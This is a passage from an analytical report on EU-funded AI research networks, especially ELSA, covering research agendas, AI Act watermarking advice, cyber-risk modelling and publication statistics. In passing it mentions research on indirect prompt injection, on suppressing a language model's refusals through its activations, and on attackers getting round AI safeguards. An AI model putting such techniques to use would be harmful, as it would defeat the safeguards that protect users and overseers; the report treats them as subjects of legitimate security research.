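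The EU already tracks researchers in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund training and mobility. They must complete a questionnaire when their fellowship ends and another two years later. The programme's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* (2025) reports that most stay in Europe. ELLIS could email the same questions to its 58 graduates.

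## Research agendas and advice to policymakers

The networks also tried to influence what the EU would fund after them. A topic could go through five stages on its way to a grant:

1. Researchers and companies discuss problems at workshops.
2. Each network publishes a strategic research agenda, which sets out the problems it thinks researchers should work on and funders should pay for.
3. The networks write a joint agenda.
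4. Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, writes a roadmap for the whole field.
5. The Commission publishes a work programme containing its calls for proposals.

VISION, the coordinating project, helped with the first and third stages. It ran free "theme development workshops" to identify challenges for European AI and feed them into the research agenda. A one-day workshop in September 2023 covered trusted AI. TAILOR and ELISE led the work on the joint agenda, and VISION supported and promoted it, according to CORDIS. VISION also gave the networks a common visual identity, built a prototype map of who works on what in European AI, and organised regular meetings. The networks' communications staff met every month, but the working group on the joint agenda met only occasionally.

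Adra represents researchers and companies in a formal partnership with the Commission, and CLAIRE and ELLIS were among its founders. *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) is its current roadmap. Fredrik Heintz led TAILOR, and the leaders of the other three ICT-48 research networks (Kaski, Lukowicz and Kompatsiaris) are on the roadmap's list of people who helped. Mario Fritz of ELSA is not on the list, although Angelov reports that ELSA contributed.

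The 2022 call that funded dAIEDGE, ELIAS and ENFIELD is good evidence that Adra's roadmap, the SRIDA, affects funding. In the call text, available on CORDIS, the Commission pointed applicants to technologies "prioritised in the latest SRIDA". But the latest version at that time dated from September 2020, the month in which most of the ICT-48 networks started work, so their own agendas came too late to influence it. The call is therefore not evidence that the networks' agendas affect funding.

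### What the agendas say about safety

| Agenda | Main themes | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| ELISE, 2021 | Security and privacy; explainable AI; trustworthiness and certification; combining AI systems; ethics and social impact | Part of the overall aim of "safe and effective" AI |
| TAILOR, for 2022 to 2030 | A larger research network; scientific foundations that industry can use; cooperation with government and society | One of several dimensions of trustworthy AI |
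| ELSA, 2023 | Robustness and safety; private collaborative learning; human oversight | The subject of the whole agenda |
| Joint agenda, 2024 | Nine challenges, including faster research with AI and the technical foundations of trustworthy AI | A new priority on safe and reliable foundation models |

ELISE's agenda linked 16 research programmes, according to FCAI's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres publishes strategic research agenda*. Its researchers wanted machine learning to be "aligned with society's values and concerns". ELISE used "aligned" broadly, to mean that research and technology should meet society's needs, rather than in the frontier-safety sense of giving a model the right aims.

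According to CORDIS, TAILOR aimed to turn scientific results into technical requirements that industry would adopt. This would help a safety engineer who has to write a specification, but it assumes that researchers know how to state the requirement. They do not yet know how to do so for a general-purpose model that must not deceive its users, as they do for a traffic light that must not be red and green at once.

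ELSA went furthest on safety, though its own budget was tiny compared with spending on AI development. In CISPA's *ELSA publishes strategic research agenda*, Fritz argues that society should invest at least as much in AI security as in AI development, and perhaps much more.

None of these agendas makes misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities or loss of control a main theme. ELSA's challenge on human oversight comes closest, since it includes keeping AI systems controllable. A likely reason for the gap is that the networks built their agendas around the expertise of their members, few of whom worked on frontier safety. Timing is a less likely reason. ELISE and TAILOR planned their agendas before ChatGPT, when few European funders were asking about such dangers, but ELSA's agenda and the joint one came later.

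ELSA intended to update its agenda constantly. Angelov's slides from April 2026 still list new versions of the agenda and of ELSA's contribution to Adra's roadmap as due in 2025. There is no sign that either appeared, and the public version of the agenda is still 1.0, from August 2023. By April 2026, companies had gone from releasing chatbots to releasing agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

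### How foundation models reached a funded call

Safe and reliable foundation models first appear as a topic in ELSA's agenda of August 2023, as the case study on large language models that ELLIS Freiburg outlines. They were not one of ELISE's themes in 2021.

Two weeks later, six networks released the first version of the joint agenda, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). By the 2024 version, foundation models had become a separate priority. The European Commission says this priority focuses on the models' impact on AI research and their compliance with regulation. Compliance is a useful goal, but it is narrower than safety. Even if developers properly document a model's training data and respect copyright, the model may still help someone break into a computer network.

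Adra's roadmap of February 2024 has six main priorities, or "big tickets". The second is effective and trustworthy general-purpose technology, which includes generative AI. Heintz and colleagues also call for open European language models that comply with data protection and intellectual property law. They warn that companies deploy new methods faster than anyone can understand the effects, and recommend small-scale trials before wide release.

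Funded calls on foundation models followed. ELLIOT won a 2024 call, and a 2025 call was for foundation models tailored to science, according to CORDIS.

It is harder to say whether the agendas caused these calls. Adra wrote its roadmap for the 2025 to 2027 work programme, so the Commission was already funding foundation models before those recommendations could take effect. ChatGPT had also made these models an obvious subject for any research funder. The 2025 call matches the roadmap better, because it falls within that period and the roadmap's fifth priority is AI for science. But the Commission also mentions similar efforts by NASA, Germany's Helmholtz Association and the University of Michigan, so it had other examples to follow.

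The emphasis also changed. The networks had asked for safe and reliable foundation models, but ELLIOT's main task is to build capable ones, and the 2025 call is about making them useful to scientists.

### Marking AI-generated images

ELSA reached policymakers more directly by advising on the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) of the Act requires companies whose systems generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible.

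The Commission ordered three studies to help experts write a code of practice on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). Researchers in Italy and Spain led the studies on text and audio, and Fritz led the one on images and video, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act machine-readable labelling* (2025) reports. Fritz worked under a separate contract as an independent expert, but ELSA counts the image and video study as part of its policy impact.

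Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, compares four methods:

- **Signed metadata.** The image generator attaches a note to the file saying that the image is artificial, and seals it with a digital signature. If somebody changes the image or the note, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot leaves the note behind, and many websites delete such notes to save space. A signature also doesn't prove that the note was true in the first place.
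- **Unsigned metadata.** This is simpler and cheaper, but anyone can edit or remove it.
- **Invisible watermarks.** The generator changes the pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but software can detect. The pattern usually survives a screenshot, though heavy cropping or a deliberate attack can destroy it.
- **Detection without a mark.** Software such as AI4Media's RINE judges the image itself. Under controlled conditions, many detectors are right 80% to 99% of the time, but they do much worse on new generators.

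Fritz concludes that no single method is enough and recommends combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark. As an invented example, suppose websites remove the metadata from 60% of AI-generated images and ordinary editing destroys the watermark in 10%. If the two losses are independent, only 6% of images lose both marks. The calculation does not apply to people who set out to deceive, because they will try to remove both.

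The final code of practice closely matches this advice. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires companies that sign it to mark images, video and audio with at least two layers: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs no mark. Detection that does not rely on a mark is optional. Companies may use another technique if they can prove it works at least as well.

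The code is stricter than the study on watermarking. Fritz recommended watermarks "whenever feasible" but found it hard to commit to a specific approach because many methods were still at the research stage. Bontcheva and colleagues normally require signatories to use both layers, although the code is voluntary.

This is the best evidence that ELSA's expertise affected regulation. The Commission ordered the study for this purpose, the organisers planned to show early results to companies in September 2025, and the code followed in June 2026. Still, Bontcheva and colleagues attribute the finding that one technique is not enough only to unnamed "scientific reports". LexisNexis reports that the studies as a group favoured several layers, and some companies were already using both methods. Fritz's study probably strengthened the case for a rule that had other support.

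### Workshops on general-purpose models

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has held workshops on testing models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. ELSA lists contributions to two of the workshops.

The first workshop took place online on 13 December 2024, according to SCAI's *European AI Office Workshop* (2024). ELSA contributed a talk on what AI developers had failed to learn from cybersecurity, which is the argument of Fritz's 2025 paper on general-purpose models. More than 70 organisations took part in the workshop.

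The second was in Brussels on 28 April 2025, where ELSA contributed to a panel on loss of control. According to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, the Danish version of the announcement, participants would discuss criteria for judging safety evaluations. Reviewers would apply the criteria to recent evaluations, and the AI Office would then publish a summary of their strengths and weaknesses. The announcement does not mention ELSA.

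Loss of control became part of EU policy. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, lists it among four systemic risks in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But the AI Office had already made loss of control a topic for the December 2024 workshop, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Call for evaluators*. ELSA's panel came four months later, so it was not the source of the idea. The panel may have improved the discussion, but no official text shows that it changed a rule.

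The ELSA network also claims to have influenced a national agency. According to a report on ELSA's first year, published on the trade-fair website Valve World Expo, 2023 research by Fritz and colleagues on indirect prompt injection helped bring about a position paper on large language models from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The claim is plausible and suggests that a timely discovery can influence policy faster than a research agenda can.

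### The cybersecurity study with SaferAI

ELSA's clearest contribution to frontier AI safety is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much AI helps criminals and hostile states attack computer systems. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, led the project. Fritz was one of 20 researchers, and ELSA funded part of his work.

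AI companies often test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it passes a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that this does not measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it. They estimate the expected damage per year instead:

expected damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year. If 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs EUR 200,000, the expected annual damage is EUR 20 million. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 25, the success rate to 6% and the cost per success to EUR 220,000. No factor rises by more than a quarter, but the expected damage almost doubles, to EUR 39.6 million.

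Murray and colleagues built nine such models, for attacks ranging from ransomware to the disruption of infrastructure. They estimated each one in three steps:

1. They estimated the damage with little or no use of AI, from data on past attacks, and had an expert check the figures.
2. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the other eight, language models played the part of the experts.
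3. They drew many random values from the range of estimates for each factor and combined them, which gave a range for the total damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed, so AI helped attackers attack more often and succeed more often. An AI system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks would increase the damage much further. AI systems have improved quickly since then, so the estimate for such a system is probably more relevant now.

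Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. In the one model that both groups estimated, the language models predicted less damage than the human experts and were more confident. The human experts also disagreed widely about the number of attackers and attacks. Errors in the estimates multiply, so if every factor is 20% too high, the final result is more than twice the true value. The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, and they leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response.

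The method is still useful for finding where experts disagree. If two advisers give very different totals, a regulator can check whether they differ on the number of attackers or on the chance of success, and then look for better data on that point. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm. No official text appears to have done this yet based on their study.

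The project also shows that ELSA could work on dangerous capabilities without a new agenda. The project needed one experienced researcher, a small part of a grant and a partner organisation that already worked on frontier risks.

### Who writes the agenda and who gets the money

Researchers recommend topics and then apply for the money, which is an obvious objection to this system. Yiannis Kompatsiaris helped with the Adra roadmap that made general-purpose AI a priority, and now coordinates ELLIOT. Angelov's slides list ELSA's policy advice one page before the new grants that ELSA's members had won or applied for. The first objective of TAILOR's roadmap was to strengthen and enlarge the network of research centres that TAILOR belonged to.

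None of this is evidence of misconduct. The Commission writes the calls, anyone can read the roadmaps, and outside experts score the proposals. But the experts judge how well a proposal fits the call, not whether the Commission chose the right priorities. People who helped to write the roadmap also have more time to prepare a bid and know the intent behind each priority.

The defence is that writing a research agenda requires knowledge of the field. An official without technical training could easily have funded years of research on detecting AI-generated images without knowing that detectors tend to fail on new generators. Fritz knew this and told the Commission to treat detection as a backup. In a specialised field, almost anyone qualified to give such advice is also qualified to apply for a grant, so excluding all possible applicants would leave very few advisers.

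This is a good argument for consulting the networks, but a weaker one for relying mainly on them. Experts are good at ranking the problems they work on, but less likely to recommend a field where they have no experience and would lose to other applicants. Frontier AI safety was such a field for most of the networks' members. The Commission could reduce this bias cheaply by paying a few outside researchers to review each draft roadmap and name the most important problem it omits.

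## What the publication and participation figures show

The European Commission credits the four ICT-48 research networks with close to 4,000 publications, and the networks as a whole with over 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations. It does not explain how it counted these figures. The networks' reports suggest that the publication total depends on a very broad definition of "publication".

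### Where 4,000 publications could come from

| Network | Publications reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | more than 100 | first 18 months |
| HumanE-AI-Net | 82 | first 18 months |
| AI4Media | more than 430 | whole grant |
| ELISE | no total | – |
| ELSA | more than 120 | first 18 months |
| ELSA | more than 220 | to June 2025 |

Later figures for TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net are scarce. An undated University of Freiburg page puts TAILOR's publications at more than 190, while HumanE-AI-Net's final account on CORDIS mentions only "an impressive number".

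If TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net had both doubled their publication rate after the first 18 months, TAILOR would have finished with about 430 publications and HumanE-AI-Net with about 360. Adding AI4Media's 430 gives roughly 1,200, so ELISE would have needed nearly 2,800 to bring the total to 4,000.

ELISE's final report on CORDIS suggests how the network could have reached 2,800 papers. The doctoral and postdoctoral programme that ELISE supported had 434 recruits and 296 senior advisers. If ELISE counted every paper by any of these 730 people, the total would be fewer than four each over four years. This broad counting is probably the main explanation, although the Commission may also have counted some joint papers twice. If ELISE did count this way, most of the 4,000 papers came from people with some connection to a network, whether or not the network paid for the research.

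### What the grants paid per paper

Dividing the EUR 48 million for the ICT-48 networks by 4,000 papers gives EUR 12,000 a paper. If a doctoral researcher writes four papers in four years, each paper costs EUR 62,500, based on the EUR 50,000 a year assumed earlier plus 25% for overheads. That second figure excludes computing, travel, and the time of supervisors and co-authors.

| Grant | Money (EUR million) | Papers | EUR per paper | Share of EUR 62,500 |
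|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT-48 networks together | 48 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 19% |
| AI4Media | 12 | 430 | 27,900 | 45% |
| ELSA, including UK and Swiss money | 10 | 220 | 45,500 | 73% |
| Lancaster University's part of ELSA | 0.5 | 22 | 22,700 | 36% |

The Lancaster figures come from the university's *Lancaster research benefits from extension to European AI centre of excellence*. Counting only the EU's EUR 7.5 million, ELSA's funding works out to about EUR 34,000 per paper.

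The true shares must be lower, because the networks also spent money on meetings, research visits and small grants to companies. Other funders, such as universities and national research councils, therefore paid for much of the work, and for most of it in the ICT-48 networks.

Lancaster produced a tenth of ELSA's papers with a twentieth of the money. Its researchers may have been unusually productive, or they may have had more support from elsewhere. Its low cost per paper could reflect either, so it is not enough to show that Lancaster was efficient.

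ELSA's cost per paper has probably fallen since June 2025. The network published more than 120 papers in its first 18 months, according to CORDIS, and about 100 in the next 15 or 16. At that pace it would have reached about 310 by August 2026. The extra year probably brought no new EU money, so the cost would then be about EUR 32,000 a paper.

### Acknowledgements and attribution

Engel describes ELSA's papers as "ELSA-acknowledging", meaning that their authors thanked the network for support, which could be anything from a train ticket to three years of salary. Researchers usually thank all their funders, and each funder can then report the whole paper as its own. For example, one of the papers on AI agents that ELLIOT helped to fund acknowledges six other public grants. If all seven funders count it, it appears seven times in their combined statistics.

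Some papers on CORDIS's public list for the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) are older than the network. The list includes identifiers that show when a draft first circulated. At least nine of the first 200 distinct titles circulated before ELSA started in September 2022, and two of those nine had already appeared at conferences that summer. ELSA cannot have paid for the original research behind those two, but it may have helped to finish some of the other seven.

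To measure what the grants added, an evaluator would have to estimate what the same laboratories would have done without them. This would require comparing their paper counts before and after the grants with those of similar laboratories that did not get the money, because AI research grew everywhere in these years.

In a hypothetical example, the laboratories in a winning consortium publish 40 joint papers a year before the grant and 70 afterwards. Laboratories in the rejected consortia go from 40 to 60 over the same period. The winners gained 30 papers a year, but 20 of those probably reflect the growth of the field, so the estimated effect of the grant is 10 papers a year.

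An evaluator could compare the funded groups with the ten consortia, out of 14 applicants, that failed to become ICT-48 networks, or with the more than 70 organisations that asked to join TAILOR but did not become partners. The winners were presumably stronger to begin with, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. Matching laboratories with similar publication records before 2020 could reduce this problem. Many of the groups that TAILOR left out became network members anyway, which would make the grants look less effective than they were.

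### Whether the networks joined groups together

A network of excellence is supposed to make separate laboratories work together, so joint papers are a better test than total output. TAILOR is the only ICT-48 network with a published count of them. According to CORDIS, just over 14 of its first 100 or so articles involved two or more partners. The rest involved only one, although that partner may have worked with people outside the network.

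TAILOR had 54 partners at the time, or 1,431 possible pairs. If each of the 14 articles had joined a different pair, they would have connected about 1% of the possible pairs. Nobody expected every laboratory to write with every other, but this is far less collaboration than a single distributed centre would have.

The pandemic is a good reason for a slow start. TAILOR held no in-person project meetings in those 18 months, and a new collaboration often takes a year or more to produce a paper. The figure for the end of the grant would be much more informative, but the network's public results don't include it.

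According to CORDIS, HumanE-AI-Net's microprojects, each of which needed at least two partners, led to 82 publications over the same 18 months. This suggests that requiring a partner worked better than encouraging one, even during the pandemic. However, this total is weaker evidence than a count of joint papers, because a microproject could include research a partner was already doing, and two partners could work on the same project but publish separately.

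According to CORDIS, ELISE prepared a report on joint projects at the end of its grant, including statistics for monitoring its research agenda. The network's public summary includes none of those statistics. The final report of VISION, the coordinating project, on CORDIS, *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI*, does not include the number of papers written across networks.

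Such a number is not difficult to collect. The EU's partnership on 6G and other communication networks surveys its projects about their publications, and SNS JU (2026) reports that 298 of 1,415 publications in 2025, or 21%, came from collaboration between projects. This is a stricter test than TAILOR's because it requires authors from two separate grants. Telecommunications companies may have more reason to work together than AI laboratories, so the two percentages do not show which programme was better at encouraging collaboration.

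The papers on ELSA's list include both new and existing collaborations between laboratories. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* brought together Dimosthenis Karatzas's group in Barcelona, Antti Honkela's privacy researchers and Mario Fritz. It came out of ELSA's use case on documents, so the network probably led to the collaboration. Fritz has also written several papers on certified robustness with Marta Kwiatkowska at Oxford and Tobias Lorenz. The three had circulated a draft in August 2021, a year before ELSA began, so the network did not introduce them, though it may have helped them to continue.

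### How much of ELSA's research was about safety

Sorting the same 200 titles by their main subject gives a rough answer.

| Main subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, security and reliability | 58 | Certified defences for malware detectors |
| Explanations, human oversight and governance | 28 | When an algorithm should leave a decision to a person |
| Privacy and collaborative learning | 19 | Working out whose data a model was trained on |
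| Safety and security of language and multimodal models | 10 | Hidden instructions in text that a model reads |
| Fairness | 9 | Proving that a model treats similar people alike |
| Deepfakes and manipulated images | 6 | Detecting deepfakes from only a few examples |
| Misaligned goals or loss of control | 2 | Risks of open-ended AI agents |
| Other subjects | 68 | Matching astronauts' photographs to places on Earth |

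About two thirds of the papers concern trustworthy AI. Most of these deal with robustness, explanations or privacy, the subjects of ELSA's three grand challenges, so the network largely did what it had promised.

The other third includes papers on auctions, speech enhancement, faster language models and training a model on mathematics questions. Some of these methods may later help safety researchers, but counting all 220 papers as research on safe and secure AI would overestimate the network's safety research by about half.

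Only 12 of the 200 papers are mainly about the safety or security of large models, or about loss of control. Some of this work is close to frontier safety. One paper shows how to suppress a language model's refusals by changing its internal activations, and another uses activations to detect when a model has drifted from its user's task. The two papers on misaligned goals or loss of control are *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a 2023 paper by a large group including Umang Bhatt, and an early version of Sheth and colleagues' argument about open-ended agents. If every paper had cost the same, these 12 would account for about EUR 600,000 of ELSA's EUR 10 million.

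Titles are an imperfect guide to a paper's subject. A paper on combining several synthetic datasets, for example, counts here as "other", but it may well serve privacy research, since Honkela is one of its two authors. The robustness row includes methods that help a vision system adapt to new conditions, which some readers would regard as ordinary engineering rather than safety research. The sample is also not random, because the list puts journal articles before conference papers. The sample leaves out the cybersecurity study with SaferAI, which deals directly with dangerous capabilities. At least one study of models designed to be easy to interpret seems to appear twice, as a journal article and as an earlier draft with a different title. Reclassifying a dozen papers would change the totals slightly, but robustness would still be by far the largest safety subject and loss of control one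 of the smallest.

### "80% top tier venues"

Angelov reports that 80% of ELSA's publications appeared in "top tier venues", meaning the most selective conferences and journals. There is no agreed list of such venues. Engel names NeurIPS, ICML and USENIX as examples, while Lancaster University also includes IJCNN, a conference on neural networks. Lancaster's own share is 15 of 22 papers (68%), but the university describes these as "submitted" to top publications and conferences rather than accepted.

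The full list also contains workshop papers, a poster, and two national conference overviews of an Italian laboratory's research. These could all fit within the remaining 20%, so the claim may be correct.

Acceptance at a selective conference is reasonable evidence that a paper is original and technically sound, but not that it is about safety. The paper on auctions appeared at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, so it presumably counts towards the 80%.

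Publication counts also give every paper the same weight. Fritz and colleagues' 2023 study of indirect prompt injection is one of 200 entries and appeared at a workshop, but it probably mattered more to AI security than dozens of the other papers combined. Citation counts would capture some of this difference, but neither the Commission nor ELSA gives them.

### Researchers, organisations and companies

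The number of participants also depends on whether organisations that belong to several networks are counted more than once. *AI research & innovation ecosystem mapping* (Lazo, 2024) presents a survey of nine networks that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, carried out for VISION. The networks listed 334 member organisations between them. TNO received 269 responses, and 228 remained after it removed duplicates from organisations that belonged to more than one network. If the organisations that did not respond overlapped to the same extent, the nine networks had about 280 different members.

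The two research movements, CLAIRE and ELLIS, also overlapped. CLAIRE counted 12 of its members among the 23 partners of ELISE, the network that grew out of ELLIS. This overlap may have helped the two movements work together, but it also means the same institution can appear in the membership figures of CLAIRE, ELLIS and several networks.

The Commission's figure of 1,000 researchers looks low compared with its figure for publications. ELISE's doctoral and postdoctoral programme alone involved 730 people, and TAILOR said it brought together 150 laboratories. The Commission may have defined researchers narrowly and papers broadly. If so, dividing papers by researchers would not give a meaningful result.

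The networks could not have employed even 1,000 people for the full three or four years of their grants. Split among 1,000 people, EUR 100 million is EUR 100,000 each, or two years of a doctoral researcher's salary before overheads. Most participants must have taken part alongside a job that someone else paid for.

The figure for industry is just as loosely defined. ELISE kept a list of more than 80 companies that had worked with the ELLIS doctoral and postdoctoral programme. Some had long-term partnerships, while others had taken part in a single event or sponsored a symposium. A total of 100 industry organisations could therefore mean 100 companies doing research with the networks, or far fewer research partners and many occasional sponsors.

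### Official evaluations

Two official assessments covered the programmes that funded the networks, but both came too early to judge the final results of the first group, the four ICT-48 research networks. The Commission published its evaluation of Horizon 2020 in January 2024, seven months before those networks finished. The ICT-48 projects received less than 0.07% of the programme's budget, so their results, good or bad, could not have visibly changed its average.

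In a May 2024 report on EU investment in AI, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money. The Court also wanted the Commission to do more to get projects to put their results to use. This criticism applies to AI funding in general, so it can't be used to judge whether ELISE or TAILOR did better or worse than other projects. It does support looking beyond publications, since a paper can count as a success in a project's final report even if nobody uses it.

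The EU has evaluated other research partnerships more thoroughly. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, which the EU ran with the pharmaceutical industry, commissioned an analysis of its publications from 2010 to 2020. IMI (2021) measured academic impact by citations and collaboration by co-authorship, and calculated a collaboration index for each project. The Commission could do the same for the AI networks, starting with the public list of ELSA's papers.

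## What remained after the grants ended

The EU had tried once before to build lasting networks of excellence. Under its Sixth Framework Programme (2002 to 2006), it introduced the network of excellence as a separate type of grant. The partners promised to integrate parts of their research permanently. They would share equipment and plan their work together, and continue to do so after the grant ended, usually after four or five years.

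### The networks of the 2000s

Most of those networks did not become self-supporting. The European Court of Auditors examined them in 2009 and found that they had improved cooperation between laboratories, but that expecting them to support themselves after the first grant had been unrealistic. A laboratory's salaries, buildings and promotions depend on its own university, which has little reason to let a consortium decide what its professors work on. The Commission had also tied the size of each grant to the number of researchers involved, which rewarded big consortia, the hardest kind to integrate. In 2004 an expert panel chaired by the economist Ramon Marimon had warned that the right size for a partnership varies from field to field.

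The Commission funded far fewer of these networks under the next programme, and Horizon 2020 dropped them as a separate grant type. ICT-48 brought back the name and much of the purpose but used ordinary research grants.

Two of the older networks, both in computing, lasted longer than most because they won further EU grants. PASCAL, a machine-learning network, started in 2003, and a second grant kept it going until 2013. Many of its contacts outlasted the funding, and many of its laboratories later joined ELLIS. Researchers also went on using the pictures from its best-known product, an annual image-recognition contest, for years after the last contest in 2012. HiPEAC, a computer-architecture network, started in 2004 and has continued through a series of EU grants.

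### The networks that ended in 2024

When the ICT-48 grants ended, the networks' members became separate laboratories again, but the organisations around them carried on. ELLIS still recruits doctoral students across Europe, and CLAIRE continues under its new name, CAIRNE. The doctoral academy AIDA still runs courses, mostly taught by lecturers paid by their own universities. Universities and research institutes also pay most of the cost of ELLIS's sites, with help from companies, donors and newer EU projects such as ELIAS and ELLIOT.

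How well research from a network survives depends partly on how much upkeep the research needs. TAILOR's layer for enforcing logical rules is a published method that anyone can reimplement in ten years. AI4Media's image detector needs regular retraining, and its developers will need another funder each time a project such as vera.ai ends.

The Commission had planned for this problem by telling the networks to put their tools on the AI-on-demand platform, where others could find them. The platform still had a research portal in April 2026, but TAILOR's entry there contains only a short description, a link to the network's website and six objectives, so it is of little use to anyone looking for the network's results. The entry also lists the wrong dates for TAILOR, September 2021 to August 2023, which is half the time the network actually ran.

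The mistake is minor, but it suggests that nobody from TAILOR checked the record after the project ended. A useful entry would tell an engineer which software exists, whether it still runs and whom to ask about it, and somebody would have to update it every year. The platform has the same weakness as the networks, because the EU has funded it through successive projects, beginning with AI4EU in 2019.

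### How ELSA ended

ELSA held its last general assembly at CISPA in Saarbrücken from 5 to 7 May 2026. It invited the other EU networks, companies and policymakers (ELLIS, *Final ELSA General Assembly*). Small companies could compete for a "Newcomer" or "Rising Star" award. ELSA's grant ended on 31 August, the same day dAIEDGE was due to finish.

ELSA left behind more than 60 programs and tools, by Angelov's count. The European Innovation Radar, which the Commission uses to pick out promising results from EU projects, featured six ELSA innovations in June 2025, according to Engel. These figures don't show whether anyone will maintain the software. If each of the 60 tools needed two weeks of maintenance a year, the work would take nearly three full-time engineers and cost about EUR 200,000 a year at the salary assumed earlier for a postdoctoral researcher. The developers will probably maintain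 a few popular tools while the rest gradually stop working.

ELSA was built on ELLIS, and its organisation will most likely continue there. Angelov's diagram of the links between the EU, ELLIS and ELSA includes an ELLIS Lighthouse Committee coordinated by CISPA. A committee costs little and can keep people in touch, put consortia together and represent the field to the Commission. It cannot do much research unless its members find the money elsewhere, and Angelov's slides mention no budget for it.

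ELSA's members began looking for that money well before the grant ended. Angelov lists four bids as part of a "bootstrapping effect", in which one grant helps researchers win the next.

| Bid | Funder | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIOT | Horizon Europe, 2024 call | Won, and running since July 2025 |
| Unnamed project | Horizon Europe, 2025 call on emerging digital technologies | Under review |
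| ELLE | Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions | In negotiations |
| Unnamed project | German research ministry | In preparation |

ELLIOT, the only confirmed award, is mainly for building models. ELLE was in negotiation and had good prospects, since negotiations normally begin only after evaluators have chosen a proposal. As a training grant, it could replace some of what ELSA offered young researchers. The German bid had not yet been submitted. Even if all four succeeded, safety research would continue only as far as each new project included it, and the slides do not give the subjects of the three other than ELLIOT.

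ELSA also has advisory roles at two national centres in related fields: a Swedish centre for the cyber-resilience of AI systems, funded by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, and SequoIA, a French research cluster on security and trust in AI. These centres are a promising sign, because national funders can support a subject for longer than a single EU project lasts. But an advisory role is weak evidence that ELSA helped to create them. Sweden and France both already had strong security research and might have set up the centres without the network.

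The network's other plans were mainly for training and contact with industry. They included a summer school on trustworthy AI in drug discovery, a hackathon on AI and cybersecurity, and a doctoral track for students who want to start companies. Angelov also lists forecasting and the "European Frontier AI Initiative", a much larger project in which ELSA had another advisory role.

### The European Future AI Initiative

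On 2 December 2026, three months after ELSA ended, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the Commission. The seven countries will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), an announcement by the French president's office.

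The laboratory will be a non-profit organisation. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed EUR 800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than EUR 1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The larger figure may include the value of the public computing time.

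Even without the computing, EFAI will be much larger than the networks. The private money alone is EUR 160 million a year, 64 times what ELSA had. EFAI could spend as much in less than eight months as the Commission says it invested in all the networks since 2020. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, also mentions 100 million hours of GPU time a year. That would keep about 11,400 GPUs, the chips researchers use to train AI models, running day and night.

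The laboratory's main aim is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese models. Le Fil IA adds that it will study new types of AI, such as models of the physical world, and Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* says the purpose is to foster new European startups. Safety is not among these main aims, though the laboratory has yet to open and could still make it a priority. ELSA, by contrast, had safety and security in its name from the beginning.

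### Is EFAI the initiative that ELSA advised?

The European Commission announced the European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin that November, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The initiative's stated aims were competitiveness, sovereignty and security in "trustworthy frontier AI". The name in ELSA's slides is slightly different and may refer to another project.

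Reports from early 2026 describe a project very like EFAI. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that France, Germany and the Commission were behind the Frontier AI Initiative, which had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March. In February, a second article by Bertuzzi (2026) described plans for a non-profit laboratory that would study reinforcement learning, AI agents, physical AI and "world models", and help its researchers start companies. Its funding, location and leadership were still undecided.

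EFAI has the same three main backers, the same non-profit form, an interest in models of the physical world and the aim of creating startups. Judging by these similarities, it is probably the same project under a new name, or a direct successor. But the Commission also used the older name for something broader. In April 2026 the Commission held an online forum of developers, investors and other experts to map existing work on frontier AI and advise on what the initiative should do. EFAI may be only one result of that process.

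Even if the link is real, EFAI is not a product of ELSA. France, Germany and the Commission started the Frontier AI Initiative, and ELSA advised it. Angelov does not describe the advice. ELSA's best chance of influence was to persuade the founders to include safety in the laboratory's research, but so far there is no public evidence that it did.

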